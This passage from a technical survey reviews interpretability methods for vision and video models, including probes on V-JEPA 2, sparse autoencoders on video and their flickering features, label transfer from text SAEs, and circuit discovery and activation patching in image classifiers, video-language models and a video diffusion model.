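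If each activation depended only on its own frame, the clip averages that the main probes used would show which positions the ball visited but not their order. For about 37% of the possible paths, both ends lie inside the starting square, so the positions fit either direction equally well. By a rough calculation, that would limit the probe's $R^2$ to about 0.63. The probe scored 0.97, so purely static features can't account for the result.

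Position combined with the frame number could still be mistaken for motion, since averaging doesn't remove information such as "on the right, late in the clip". The best evidence against this is that direction probes trained on one half of the picture also worked on the other.

The No-False-Positives test adds some independent support for the finding that speed is readable early and direction only from about a third of the way through the model. In the sixth of V-JEPA 2's 24 layers, the test flagged 214 of 1,024 axes for speed but only 40 for horizontal velocity, which depends on direction as well as speed. By the twelfth layer, the counts were 327 and 277. By the last layer, they had dropped to 45 and 2.

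The test flagged hardly any axes for direction itself, at most 21 in any of the three layers. That may be because Li and colleagues measured direction as an angle, which jumps from 180° to −180° as the ball turns past due left. The sine and cosine of the angle would have been better targets because, like the ring that Joseph and colleagues found, they have no such jump.

A linear probe can therefore read motion direction from V-JEPA 2's middle layers, and position alone doesn't explain the result. The stronger claim that V-JEPA 2 has features for direction is plausible but unproven, because the probe could be computing direction from other quantities that vary over time. Repeating the probes on clips where the object can also start off screen would be an easy improvement. Every path would then be as likely as its reverse, so a probe that used only the positions, and not their order, would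 score zero.

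## Sparse autoencoders on images and video

An SAE trains only on activations, so researchers can fit one to a video model as easily as to a language model. Interpreting the result is harder, partly because features tend to switch on and off between nearly identical frames. SAEs also have faults unrelated to video, which researchers first documented on language models.

### Cutting a clip into tokens

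The first step is to run clips through a frozen model and save the activations of one layer. Each clip gives a block of $T \times P \times D$ numbers, for $T$ time steps, $P$ patches per time step and $D$ numbers per patch. Typical sizes are:

| Model | Time steps | Patches per step | Numbers per patch | Patches per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 16 | 256 | 768 | 4,096 |
| VideoMAE | 8 | 196 | 768 | 1,568 |
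| V-JEPA 2 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 8,192 |

The researcher then flattens the block into a list of $T \cdot P$ vectors and trains the SAE to reconstruct each vector separately, as if it were one token of text.

After flattening, the SAE receives each vector without its frame number, its position in the picture, or its neighboring vectors. A single vector from a video model can still carry information about motion, because attention has already mixed information across frames, and Li and colleagues did find some temporal features in SAEs of this kind using a statistical test. But nothing in the training encourages the SAE to use the same features for an object from one frame to the next.

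Text SAEs also handle each token separately, but neighbouring words usually differ, while the same patch in two neighbouring frames often looks almost identical. This makes inconsistent features more noticeable on video. It also means that a million video patches contain much less variety than a million words. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of text, while Li and colleagues trained theirs for VideoMAE on about 6.3 million patches from 4,000 clips. Some of the trouble with video SAEs may come from too little data.

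### Why TopK features flicker

Suppose a TopK rule keeps only one feature ($k = 1$) and two features compete for a patch. Their scores are (0.51, 0.49) in one frame and (0.49, 0.51) in the next. These two pairs are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{0.51 \cdot 0.49 + 0.49 \cdot 0.51}{0.51^2 + 0.49^2} = \frac{0.4998}{0.5002} \approx 0.999$$

After the rule, the codes are (0.51, 0) and (0, 0.51). Their similarity is 0 because a tiny change in the picture has replaced one feature with the other.

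With a larger $k$, most active features stay active, but those near the cut-off can still replace one another. The reconstruction loss does little to prevent this if the two features have similar directions, since either one reconstructs the activation about equally well. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the number of active features isn't fixed, and a feature's activation shrinks gradually to zero as its own score falls.

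In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) measured how much features flicker. They trained TopK SAEs with 6,144 features, 64 of them active per patch, on DINOv2 and VideoMAE. The clips came from SSv2 and from Kinetics-400, which covers a wider range of human activities and has more camera movement. They measured steadiness by lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and in the next.

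On SSv2, the coherence score averaged 0.435 for DINOv2's raw activations and 0.277 for the SAE features, a fall of 36%. About 95% of the features scored below 0.3, Dokme and Vishwanath's threshold for coherence. A feature for a hand pushing something might be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6, so nobody could use it to follow the hand.

The 36% figure comes from DINOv2, which processes each frame separately. The problem may be smaller in VideoMAE, where the remedies that helped on DINOv2 made little difference. Dokme and Vishwanath think this is because a model pretrained on video already has coherent features.

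### Losses that steady the features

Their main remedy is a contrastive loss, which rewards the SAE for giving the same patch similar codes in consecutive frames. If $z_{t,p}$ is the code for patch $p$ in frame $t$, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{temp} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},\, z_{t+1,p})/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},\, z_{t+1,j})/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, $j$ runs over all the patches in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates the matching patch from the others. The denominator stops the SAE from giving every patch the same code. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{temp}$, so a larger $\lambda$ favours steady codes over accurate reconstruction. In the example with two features, the similarity of 0 would produce a high loss, so the SAE would learn to keep one feature on in both frames.

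A second version ("Separate") adds the same kind of loss for horizontal neighbours within a frame. A third ("Raster") strings all the patches into one sequence, row by row and frame by frame, and compares each patch with the next, so it almost never compares the same position across frames. Dokme and Vishwanath also tried Matryoshka grouping, which requires the first 20% of the features to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. The idea is that the first group will hold the broad concepts and leave the fine detail to the others. These are their main results for DINOv2 on SSv2, where $R^2$ is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs:

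| SAE | $R^2$ | Autocorrelation | Action accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw activations) | | 0.435 | 17.4 |
| Standard TopK | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
| Separate | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2 |
| Raster | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3 |
| Temporal, Matryoshka | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4 |
| Temporal, Matryoshka, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

The temporal loss alone recovers only about a seventh of the lost autocorrelation, and $R^2$ drops from 0.454 to 0.320. Most of the improvement appears when Matryoshka grouping is added. No variant uses the grouping without a contrastive loss, so the grouping's own contribution is unknown. The grouped SAEs also apply the 64-feature limit on average across a batch rather than to each patch, and this looser limit may reduce flicker by itself.

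Only the last SAE in the table is steadier than the raw activations, but it explains only 28% of their variance. A code that changes less than the activation it describes may be missing real changes in the scene. For comparison, Korznikov and colleagues' text SAEs explained about 85% of the variance, though with more active features and a much larger dictionary.

Keeping features steady at a fixed position is also an odd goal for video of moving things. When a hand moves from one patch to another, a feature for the hand should switch off in the first patch and on in the second, but the temporal loss penalises both changes. Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge this problem for camera movement and suggest matching patches by optical flow, an estimate of where each part of the picture moves. A loss of this kind has also done harm in a robot policy, as a later section describes.

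Simpler fixes worked badly. Averaging each feature's activation over time cut action classification accuracy from 19.1% to between 7 and 8%. Autocorrelation rose only to 0.280 with one setting and fell to 0.210 with another. Averaging over time should make neighbouring frames more alike, so these results are strange and the smoothing baseline may have a fault. Replacing TopK with a rule that has no hard cut-off raised accuracy to 19.8%, but the reconstruction failed, with an $R^2$ of −0.32.

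### Gains on actions and retrieval

Dokme and Vishwanath report that SAE features improve action classification by up to 3.9 percentage points, from 17.4% with raw DINOv2 activations to 21.3% with the Separate version at its strongest setting. The standard SAE accounts for 1.7 of those points. It gives the classifier 6,144 inputs instead of 768, which could improve accuracy regardless of what the features represent.

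Their own control experiment gives some support for this. They trained an SAE whose feature directions were random and fixed, so it could learn only when to activate each one. Its accuracy was 19.6%, against 19.7% for the matching SAE with learned directions. Learning the directions did improve reconstruction of whole-clip averages, raising $R^2$ from 0.578 to 0.910.

The gain also depends on the data. On Kinetics-400, the standard SAE lowered accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, and the temporal loss raised it only to 30.5%. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly mixed results on still images. With an SAE trained on ordinary photographs, DINOv2's accuracy rose slightly on new photographs and pencil sketches but fell from 75% to 66% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic pictures.

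Retrieval improved more. Dokme and Vishwanath used SSv2's action descriptions as search queries and fitted a linear map from video features to CLIP's text vectors. The top result was correct for 4.6% of queries with raw DINOv2 activations, 13.0% with the standard SAE and 13.1% with the temporal one. On VideoMAE, accuracy rose from 13.4% with raw activations to 25.6% with the standard SAE, and the best contrastive version did slightly worse than the standard SAE. The contrastive losses contributed almost nothing to retrieval.

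To check whether the larger number of features explained the gain, they ran the search with the SAE's reconstructions, which have 768 numbers like the raw activations. Accuracy was 5.4% on DINOv2 and 15.2% on VideoMAE. They take this small advantage over raw activations as evidence that sparse features match words better. But about nine tenths of the gain on DINOv2 disappears at equal width. An SAE with random directions and as many features as the trained one would have been a better comparison.

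Finally, Dokme and Vishwanath trained a classifier on the SAE features, set the ten features with the largest weights to zero, and retested the classifier. With the temporal SAE, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9%. Removing ten random features did not lower accuracy, and removing the top ten from the standard SAE lowered it by only one percentage point. They conclude that the temporal loss concentrates information about actions in a few features.

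The rest of the experiment makes that less clear. Removing the temporal SAE's top 100 features left accuracy at 16.1%, so it did less damage than removing only the top 10. Part of the drop apparently came from upsetting the balance between positive and negative weights in the classifier. For each kind of SAE, Dokme and Vishwanath also chose the trained version most sensitive to this test. Because the edit affects only the classifier's input, it can't show that DINOv2 or VideoMAE uses these features.

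### A score that depends on the measuring space

Researchers want features to be monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept. Checking thousands of features by eye takes too long, so Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed an automatic score. A separate image encoder measures the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images $n$ and $m$, and the score for feature $k$ is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

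$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n^k a_m^k\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n^k a_m^k}$$

The activations $a$ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but a rarely active feature could not then reach the paper's reported scores of up to 1.00. When 71 people judged which of two features had the more focused set of top images, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time.

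Dokme and Vishwanath applied the score to video, using SAEs for VideoMAE and DINOv2. Every SAE scored between 0.67 and 0.68 when they measured the similarity of clips with CLIP for both models. They had first measured it with each model's own activations, which gave scores of about 0.97 for VideoMAE's features and between 0.32 and 0.37 for DINOv2's.

The likely explanation is that VideoMAE gives almost any two clips similar activations, so even a feature that responded to clips at random would score highly. Pach and colleagues' own results show that the baseline score can depend heavily on which model measures similarity. The original neurons of a CLIP model averaged 0.01 when measured with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model.

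Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that the two models' features are equally monosemantic, which their evidence does not fully support. Nearly all SSv2 clips show hands and household objects, so CLIP may rate any two of them as fairly similar. The paper doesn't report the score for randomly chosen clips. If that were also about 0.67, we couldn't infer anything about either model's features from the score they share.

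### Object state changes in V-JEPA 2

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) looked for features in V-JEPA 2 that mark physical changes to objects, such as changes in shape or texture. Tjitrahardja sampled 5,000 eight-second clips, half of them with a change, from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video whose annotators marked the frame where each change begins. The training set had 3,000 clips and the test set had 2,000, with clips from the same source video always in the same set. A TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 32 of them active per patch, explained 71% of the variance in the model's activations.

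A linear probe on the SAE features was somewhat better than a probe on the raw activations at telling clips with a change from clips without one. It ranked a random clip with a change above a random clip without one 75.1% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the probe on the raw activations.

This difference is hard to interpret because the SAE probe received 524,288 numbers per clip, 16 times as many as the other probe, and Tjitrahardja fitted the two probes with different software and settings. The results also come from a single split of the data. The safer conclusion is that the SAE preserved the information the probe needed.

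To find individual features, Tjitrahardja compared each feature's average activation within about half a second of the marked frame with its average in the rest of the clip, then reviewed five clips for each of the ten features with the largest increase. Five features had a recurring theme, and the other five were ambiguous. The clearest was feature 3610, whose clips showed a hand moving an object or changing its grip on it. The other themes were broader, such as a hand approaching something it was about to touch.

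The timing evidence is weak. Tjitrahardja correlated the moment when each feature peaked with the marked moment of change across clips, and the largest correlation was 0.15. With 16,384 features, chance alone will produce some correlations nearly that large, and only the two largest would pass a standard correction for so many tests.

These low correlations don't rule out features that merely respond at a fixed time in the clip, although Tjitrahardja argues that they do. A feature that always peaked in the middle would also have a correlation near zero, because its timing would never follow the event. It could even look like a change detector if the marked frames tend to fall near the middle, and their average position is just before the middle. Shuffling the marked times between clips would test this, but the study doesn't include that control.

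The reviewed clips also can't show whether the features detect state changes. Tjitrahardja chose examples in which the feature peaked close to the marked frame, so they were bound to look well timed. The study doesn't report how strongly these features respond in clips without a state change, where hands also grip and move things. Tjitrahardja also didn't edit any feature to see whether V-JEPA 2's predictions would change. Tjitrahardja lists most of these missing controls and says that the features are not yet established as detectors of state changes. The paper does make a reasonable case that V-JEPA 2 has features related to hands and objects.

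### Do features mean what their top examples suggest?

Five clips are a small basis for naming a feature, so a fairer test is whether the name predicts where else the feature will be active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted such a test from text to still images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had a model caption every square. A language model read the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images and proposed a concept. It then received the captions of ten other images, half strongly activating and half random, and predicted the feature's activation in each square. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

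The researchers tested 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three image encoders and three datasets. The SAEs reconstructed activations well, with $R^2$ between 0.89 and 0.99, but the names predicted activations poorly, with average scores between 0.02 and 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one configuration reduced the score to about zero, so the names did carry some information. This score and the monosemanticity score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the other measures.

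Many of these SAEs were barely sparse, so their good reconstruction is not much of an achievement. About half of all features were active on each patch in the plain SAEs, and about a fifth in the TopK SAEs. Matching pursuit SAEs, which add features one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, used under 1%. Their features had the most predictive names, with an average score of about 0.35, against 0.26 for the plain SAEs and 0.08 for TopK. The low scores are therefore partly due to using SAEs that few researchers would choose to interpret.

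Chiaburu and colleagues also found monosemanticity scores close to zero, especially for the sparsest SAEs. The formula Pach and colleagues printed divides by the number of pairs. If Chiaburu and colleagues used it as printed, rarely active features would get tiny scores whatever they responded to.

The captions are also weak, because one like "brown, rough texture" omits most of what an encoder might represent. In a survey of 16 people, the score for individual images correlated with human performance at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The study raises reasonable doubts about relying on any single measure, but it doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions, because a poor SAE can miss directions that exist.

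Human labels avoid the captioning problem. Chiaburu and colleagues point to work by Klotz and colleagues (2026) that evaluates features against annotated concepts in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Olson and colleagues used ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, which belong to a tree of broader categories. For each feature, they took the set of classes that activate it, found the smallest category containing all of them, and calculated what share of that category's classes were in the set:

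$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes that activate the feature}}{\text{classes in the smallest category containing them}}$$

A feature that responds to every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also responds to trucks, the smallest category that includes both is very large, so the coverage drops to nearly 0.

Across all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model, 479 of the 491,520 SAE features tested (about 0.1%) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's own neurons. Some of these features responded to a single class, which automatically counts as full coverage. But one late layer alone had 90 features that each covered a whole category of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. This is good evidence that image SAEs can find real concepts, although such clean features are rare.

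### Random dictionaries

A random direction is an easy opponent. Korznikov and colleagues built harder ones by training SAEs with one part fixed at random values. The first had random feature directions and could learn only when to activate them. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In the third, the feature directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the results on the language model Gemma 2 2B for one common type of SAE:

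| SAE | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing one fact, leaving others alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model could also describe the features almost as well when their directions had stayed near their starting points as when the SAE was fully trained. Its descriptions were 88% accurate at predicting which passages would activate a feature, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE.

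Korznikov and colleagues say that the constrained SAEs match the trained ones, and conclude that the usual measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. "Match" slightly overstates the result, because the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at finding concepts in 21 and at editing in 20.

The near-random directions also have more freedom than the name implies. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can devote 36% of its squared length to something it has learned:

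$$0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$$

Such a vector could have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, which may be enough to pass many tests. SAEs with completely random directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. So SAEs do learn something in training, but a readable description or a useful probe is poor evidence that they have.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which features the SAEs recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, plain TopK, recovered 43%. This suggests that an SAE trained on video could easily miss a rare event, such as a cup slipping out of a hand, and still have a respectable reconstruction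 score.

One comparison on images, made by visual inspection without scores, used the pretrained CLIP dictionaries from Prisma and untrained copies with random weights. Some trained features in two of the four layers had clearer themes, but many in the other two were ambiguous. On video, Dokme and Vishwanath's SAE with random directions fits the pattern from text, since it reconstructed activations much worse than the trained SAE but classified actions just as accurately. Their study doesn't report the random SAE's monosemanticity score, which would show whether that measure distinguishes learned features from random ones.

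### Faults that SAEs already had on text

Several of these problems also occur in language models, where Korznikov and colleagues list a series of SAE failures. SAEs find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so a feature from one run, such as Tjitrahardja's 3610, might not appear in the next. SAEs are also sensitive to their settings and often generalise poorly to new tasks.

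Another fault is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for words beginning with "a" may not activate on "apple" because a separate apple feature does. Anyone who relied on the general feature would miss those cases. The visual equivalent might be a "hand" feature that fails to activate when the hand is holding a knife.

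Simple methods also often outperform SAEs in practical use. Basic alternatives beat them on AxBench, a test of steering language models, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. A weak result from a video SAE can therefore be blamed on video only if an SAE of similar size and training does better on a language model.

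Unsteady features also occur in language models. Dokme and Vishwanath took their temporal loss from an SAE for language models, which used it to encourage consistent features on neighbouring words. Video differs in degree, because near-duplicate frames make every unnecessary swap of features visible. It also adds the problem of objects moving from patch to patch.

### Borrowing labels from a language model

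One way to get words for visual features is to reuse an SAE that already has labels. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with models that combine an image encoder and a language model. In such a model, a small linear layer called a projector converts each image patch into a vector that the language model can process like a word. They kept the encoder and the language model frozen and trained only the projector, with an extra term in its loss:

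$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{text} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e_\ell) - e_\ell \rVert_2^2$$

The first term rewards correct captions and answers. The second applies the language model's existing text SAE to the patch vectors $e_\ell$ at a chosen set of layers $M$, and penalises vectors that the SAE reconstructs poorly. This trains the patch vectors towards combinations of text features that already have names.

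To test the names, the researchers took the three most active features for an image at each layer and asked another model whether at least one of their names described something visible in the image. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the answer was yes about three times as often with the extra term as without it. Image patches come to resemble text in the later layers of Gemma models even without the extra term, but they never do in Llama 3.1 8B, so the term matters more there.

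The names indicated location more reliably in some models than in others. Among active features named after an object in the picture, the most active patch was inside that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which matches whole images to captions and does little to reward encoding where things are.

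They also edited patches with the text features. Subtracting a "cat" direction from the patches showing a cat, or adding a "dog" direction, should change only that part of the model's description. A judge model scored 100 edits of each kind from 0 to 2, where 2 means the intended change happened and nothing was invented. With DINOv2, removal averaged 1.43 and replacement 1.46, compared with 1.06 and 0.99 for the best methods that used SAEs trained on images. Without the extra training term, the same edits scored 0.22 and 0.06.

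Removing a concept often had side effects. After the researchers subtracted "cat" from a picture of a cat on a couch, the model described a person on the couch wearing a white shirt and a red scarf.

This is much better evidence of control than a list of the images that most activate a feature, because the model's output changes in the intended way. But the method retrains part of the model to make it more interpretable. The names describe patches after the new projector has converted them into something like text, and may not correspond to any feature in DINOv2 or I-JEPA. Using the method on a model such as V-JEPA 2 would first require attaching a language model.

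It is also unclear how much a text dictionary could express about motion. Kravets and colleagues worked only with still images, and they note that a rare visual concept may activate a broader, less precise text feature. A ball rolling at 20° to the horizontal and slowing down probably has no counterpart in text as obvious as the one for "dog". Even on still images, I-JEPA, the closest relative of V-JEPA 2 in the study, was much harder to edit than DINOv2, with scores of 0.41 for removal and 0.81 for replacement.

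## Activation patching and circuits without a vocabulary

An SAE gives a researcher a list of candidate features but doesn't show how the model turns them into an output. Circuit analysis tries to trace that process, mostly by activation patching. Patching requires more than an SAE, which needs only activations, or a probe, which needs activations and labels. With text, nearly all of the additional requirements can be met without extra work.

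### What a circuit search needs

A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To find the components responsible, a researcher needs a matched sentence with a different answer, a single number that measures the answer, and components they can swap one at a time.

All of this is easy in this example. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and keeps every other word in place, so the positions in the two sentences match. The number to measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so the researcher can replace one head's contribution and keep the rest of the sum.

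Building the input pairs for activation patching takes work even on text. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the difficulty of building them from ordinary datasets has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

In a clip of a ball rolling left, covering the ball with a grey box removes it but adds a strange moving object that the model will respond to. A simulator can avoid this by rendering a second clip in which the ball rolls right, but the ball then passes through different patches. A patch that shows the ball in one clip shows bare floor in the other, so swapping their activations changes much more than the direction of motion.

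The output also provides no obvious number to measure, and refinement steps and rollouts make it harder to decide which activation to swap.

To test a finished circuit, the researcher runs it alone and replaces everything outside it with zeros, average activations, or activations from the corrupted input. Seth and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods. Which replacement counts as neutral is even less obvious for a video model than for a text model.

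### Circuits in image classifiers

Still images are a useful intermediate case, because the input is continuous but an image classifier has a fixed list of classes and answers in one pass. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used their method, Vi-CD, to search for circuits in two image transformers: a ViT-B trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and OpenCLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with text.

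The corrupted inputs came from a dataset in which software had cut out the main object and painted in a plausible background. A picture of a zebra on grass becomes a picture of grass. This avoids the grey box, and since the background is the same in both pictures, swapping connections that carry only background information makes little difference.

They then treated the model as a graph. Each attention head and MLP is a node, and each edge is the contribution that one node makes to a later node's input. If $r_u(x)$ is node $u$'s contribution on the real picture and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ its contribution on the painted-over one, the input to node $v$ is

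$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The search starts with every edge in the circuit and tries removing them one at a time. If removing an edge barely changes the logit difference for the target class, the edge stays out. To keep the number of edges manageable, all the heads in a layer share one input node.

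In ViT-B, circuits with under 10% of the model's edges classified images of their class almost perfectly. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and plain edge attribution patching was hardly better than removing edges at random.

But the accuracy test used only pictures of the target class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "zebra" would pass the test for zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by showing that the combined circuits for two classes can distinguish those classes.

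Repeating the search on different pictures of the same class gave different circuits. Their overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.6 to 0.8, which means two circuits of equal size would share 75 to 89% of their edges. Żukowska and colleagues think the model has several partly redundant ways to recognise each class, so each search finds one of several plausible circuits. Circuits for related classes overlapped more than those for unrelated ones. For example, the circuit for a revolver had most in common with those for rifles.

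They also used circuits for control. Writing "orange" across a photograph can make CLIP classify it as an orange. They searched for the circuit behind this effect, this time with the picture with text as the clean input and the same picture without text as the corrupted one. For each component $j$ in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised activations on the two versions to get a direction $v_j$, and subtracted that direction wherever it was present:

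$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}\right) v_j$$

With large text, the share of pictures that CLIP misread as the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. The table reports the steering strength $\alpha$ at which attacks had become about 90% less successful, so the size of this drop is not itself a finding. The more informative result is that accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only slightly, from 57.0% to 55.8%, while accuracy on pictures with text rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. When the text ran around the border, the same protection lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by seven points. Steering random circuits of the same size did not have this protective effect.

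So continuous input alone doesn't prevent a circuit search. But this model still had classes to measure, and nothing in the picture moved.

### Tracing the order of events in video-language models

Models that answer questions about a video in words do have a vocabulary. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) studied how two such models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, work out the order of events. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, five layers at a time, rather than swapping activations, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer's first token fell. This shows which routes information takes through the model, but not what that information is.

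Reversing the frames while keeping the original position codes on the video tokens lowered the probability by up to 15 percentage points. Reversing the codes instead lowered it by less than two, which suggests that they aren't the main source of information about order. Shi and colleagues suggest that this information comes from causal attention, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so the tokens of later frames can gather information from more of the video.

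The rest of the path that video information takes through the model fits that explanation. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking attention between frames reduced performance most around layer 10, by 4 to 6 points. Blocking attention from the question to the frames had its largest effect around layer 15. Blocking the answer position's direct attention to the video had almost no effect at any depth, but blocking its attention to the question reduced performance by over 40 points on some tasks. The video information apparently passes from frame to frame, then into the question, and only from there into the answer.

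The probability fell by less than 2 points when the question could attend only to the last frame, but by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions when it could attend only to the first. Shi and colleagues conclude that the last frame collects information about order. Restricting the question to the last frame over a longer span, throughout layers 10 to 20, lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, which suggests that the last frame isn't a complete summary. Deleting every video token from layer 20 onwards changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

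*Map the Flow* (2025) found similar routes in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of one video-language model, which is some evidence that the routes aren't specific to one network. *CircuitProbe* (2025) strengthens the attention heads that handle time in selected layers and reports better scores on tests of temporal understanding. That paper's two "circuits" are procedures for analysing a model rather than circuits inside it.

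These are causal results about video, but they concern the language model that receives the video tokens. They rely on a convenient number that is not available when a model outputs video.

### Patching a video generator

In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced that problem in the smallest version of Wan 2.1, which turns noise into a video over 50 steps. Their main example was a prompt for a video of a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. Cross-attention heads bring information from the prompt into the video, and the researchers wanted to know which heads determine the ball's path.

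At each step the model predicts a velocity for every patch, and no part of that vector stands for "the ball moves down". So they built a substitute. Wan makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the difference between them approximates what the prompt adds. Their measure compares the edited prediction $u_t$ with that difference, only at the patches where the ball ends up:

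$$m_t = \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{ball}} u_t(p) \cdot \left[\, u_t^{\text{prompt}}(p) - u_t^{\text{no prompt}}(p) \,\right]$$

The bracket comes from the unedited run. The researchers replaced the head's output with its average over all patches instead of corrupting the input, so they needed no second video. They estimated the effect on $m_t$ with attribution patching.

To choose which of the 50 steps to patch, they first looked at when the path forms. Attention from the video patches to the word "basketball" starts out as noise. By step 3 it marks several possible places for the ball in each frame, and by about step 5 it marks only one. They therefore patched only the first five steps, each separately.

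The scores were not enough on their own. Li, Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by score and by whether their attention followed the ball's final path, then set each group's output to zero and watched the resulting video:

| Attention follows the ball's path | Score | Video without these heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | The path collapses |
| Yes | Low | The ball starts slightly off, but the path is otherwise the same |
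| No | High | The path is the same |
| No | Low | The ball doesn't move, but the path is the same if the heads in the first two layers stay |

High scores without a matching attention pattern were false positives. This makes sense because $m_t$ measures everything the prompt contributes at the ball's location, including colour and texture, so a head that makes the ball orange can score as high as one that makes it fall. The scores also used averages as replacements at one step, while the check used zeros at every step, which could account for part of the mismatch.

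Removing one group of heads ruined the path, while removing larger groups did nothing, so the collapse isn't just the result of removing more heads. But the researchers judged the videos by eye, and most of the evidence comes from one prompt and one random seed, with a few checks on others.

They also suggested why generated balls sometimes hang in mid-air. Wan's position code makes each patch attend mostly to nearby locations, including those in other frames. If the ball settles early at an implausible height in one frame, it pulls the ball in neighbouring frames towards the same height. In one failed video, the lower of two candidate positions in frame 14 was ahead at the second step, but the upper one overtook it at the third, after the ball's position in frame 10 had settled.

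Weakening the position code's spatial effect during the first five steps should reduce this pull. On a benchmark of 343 prompts, this change raised the share of physically plausible videos from 29% to 40%, after a search for a good setting. Fine-tuning alone reached 36%, and fine-tuning with the change reached 42%. These results support the diagnosis only loosely, because the change affects every head that uses the position code, not just the competition between candidate positions.

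Some layers may not need separate patching at every denoising step. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) reports that activations in the middle block of a 30-block video generator stayed above 0.95 cosine similarity over 50 denoising steps of the same frame. After some fine-tuning, the model could skip 15 middle blocks at all but the first few steps and still keep the layout and motion. Researchers could then treat the later steps as partly interchangeable. But high similarity doesn't guarantee the same function, as VideoPrism's results on damaged clips showed. The exception for the first few steps also matters, because Wan settles the ball's path during those steps.

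### Changing a robot's instructions

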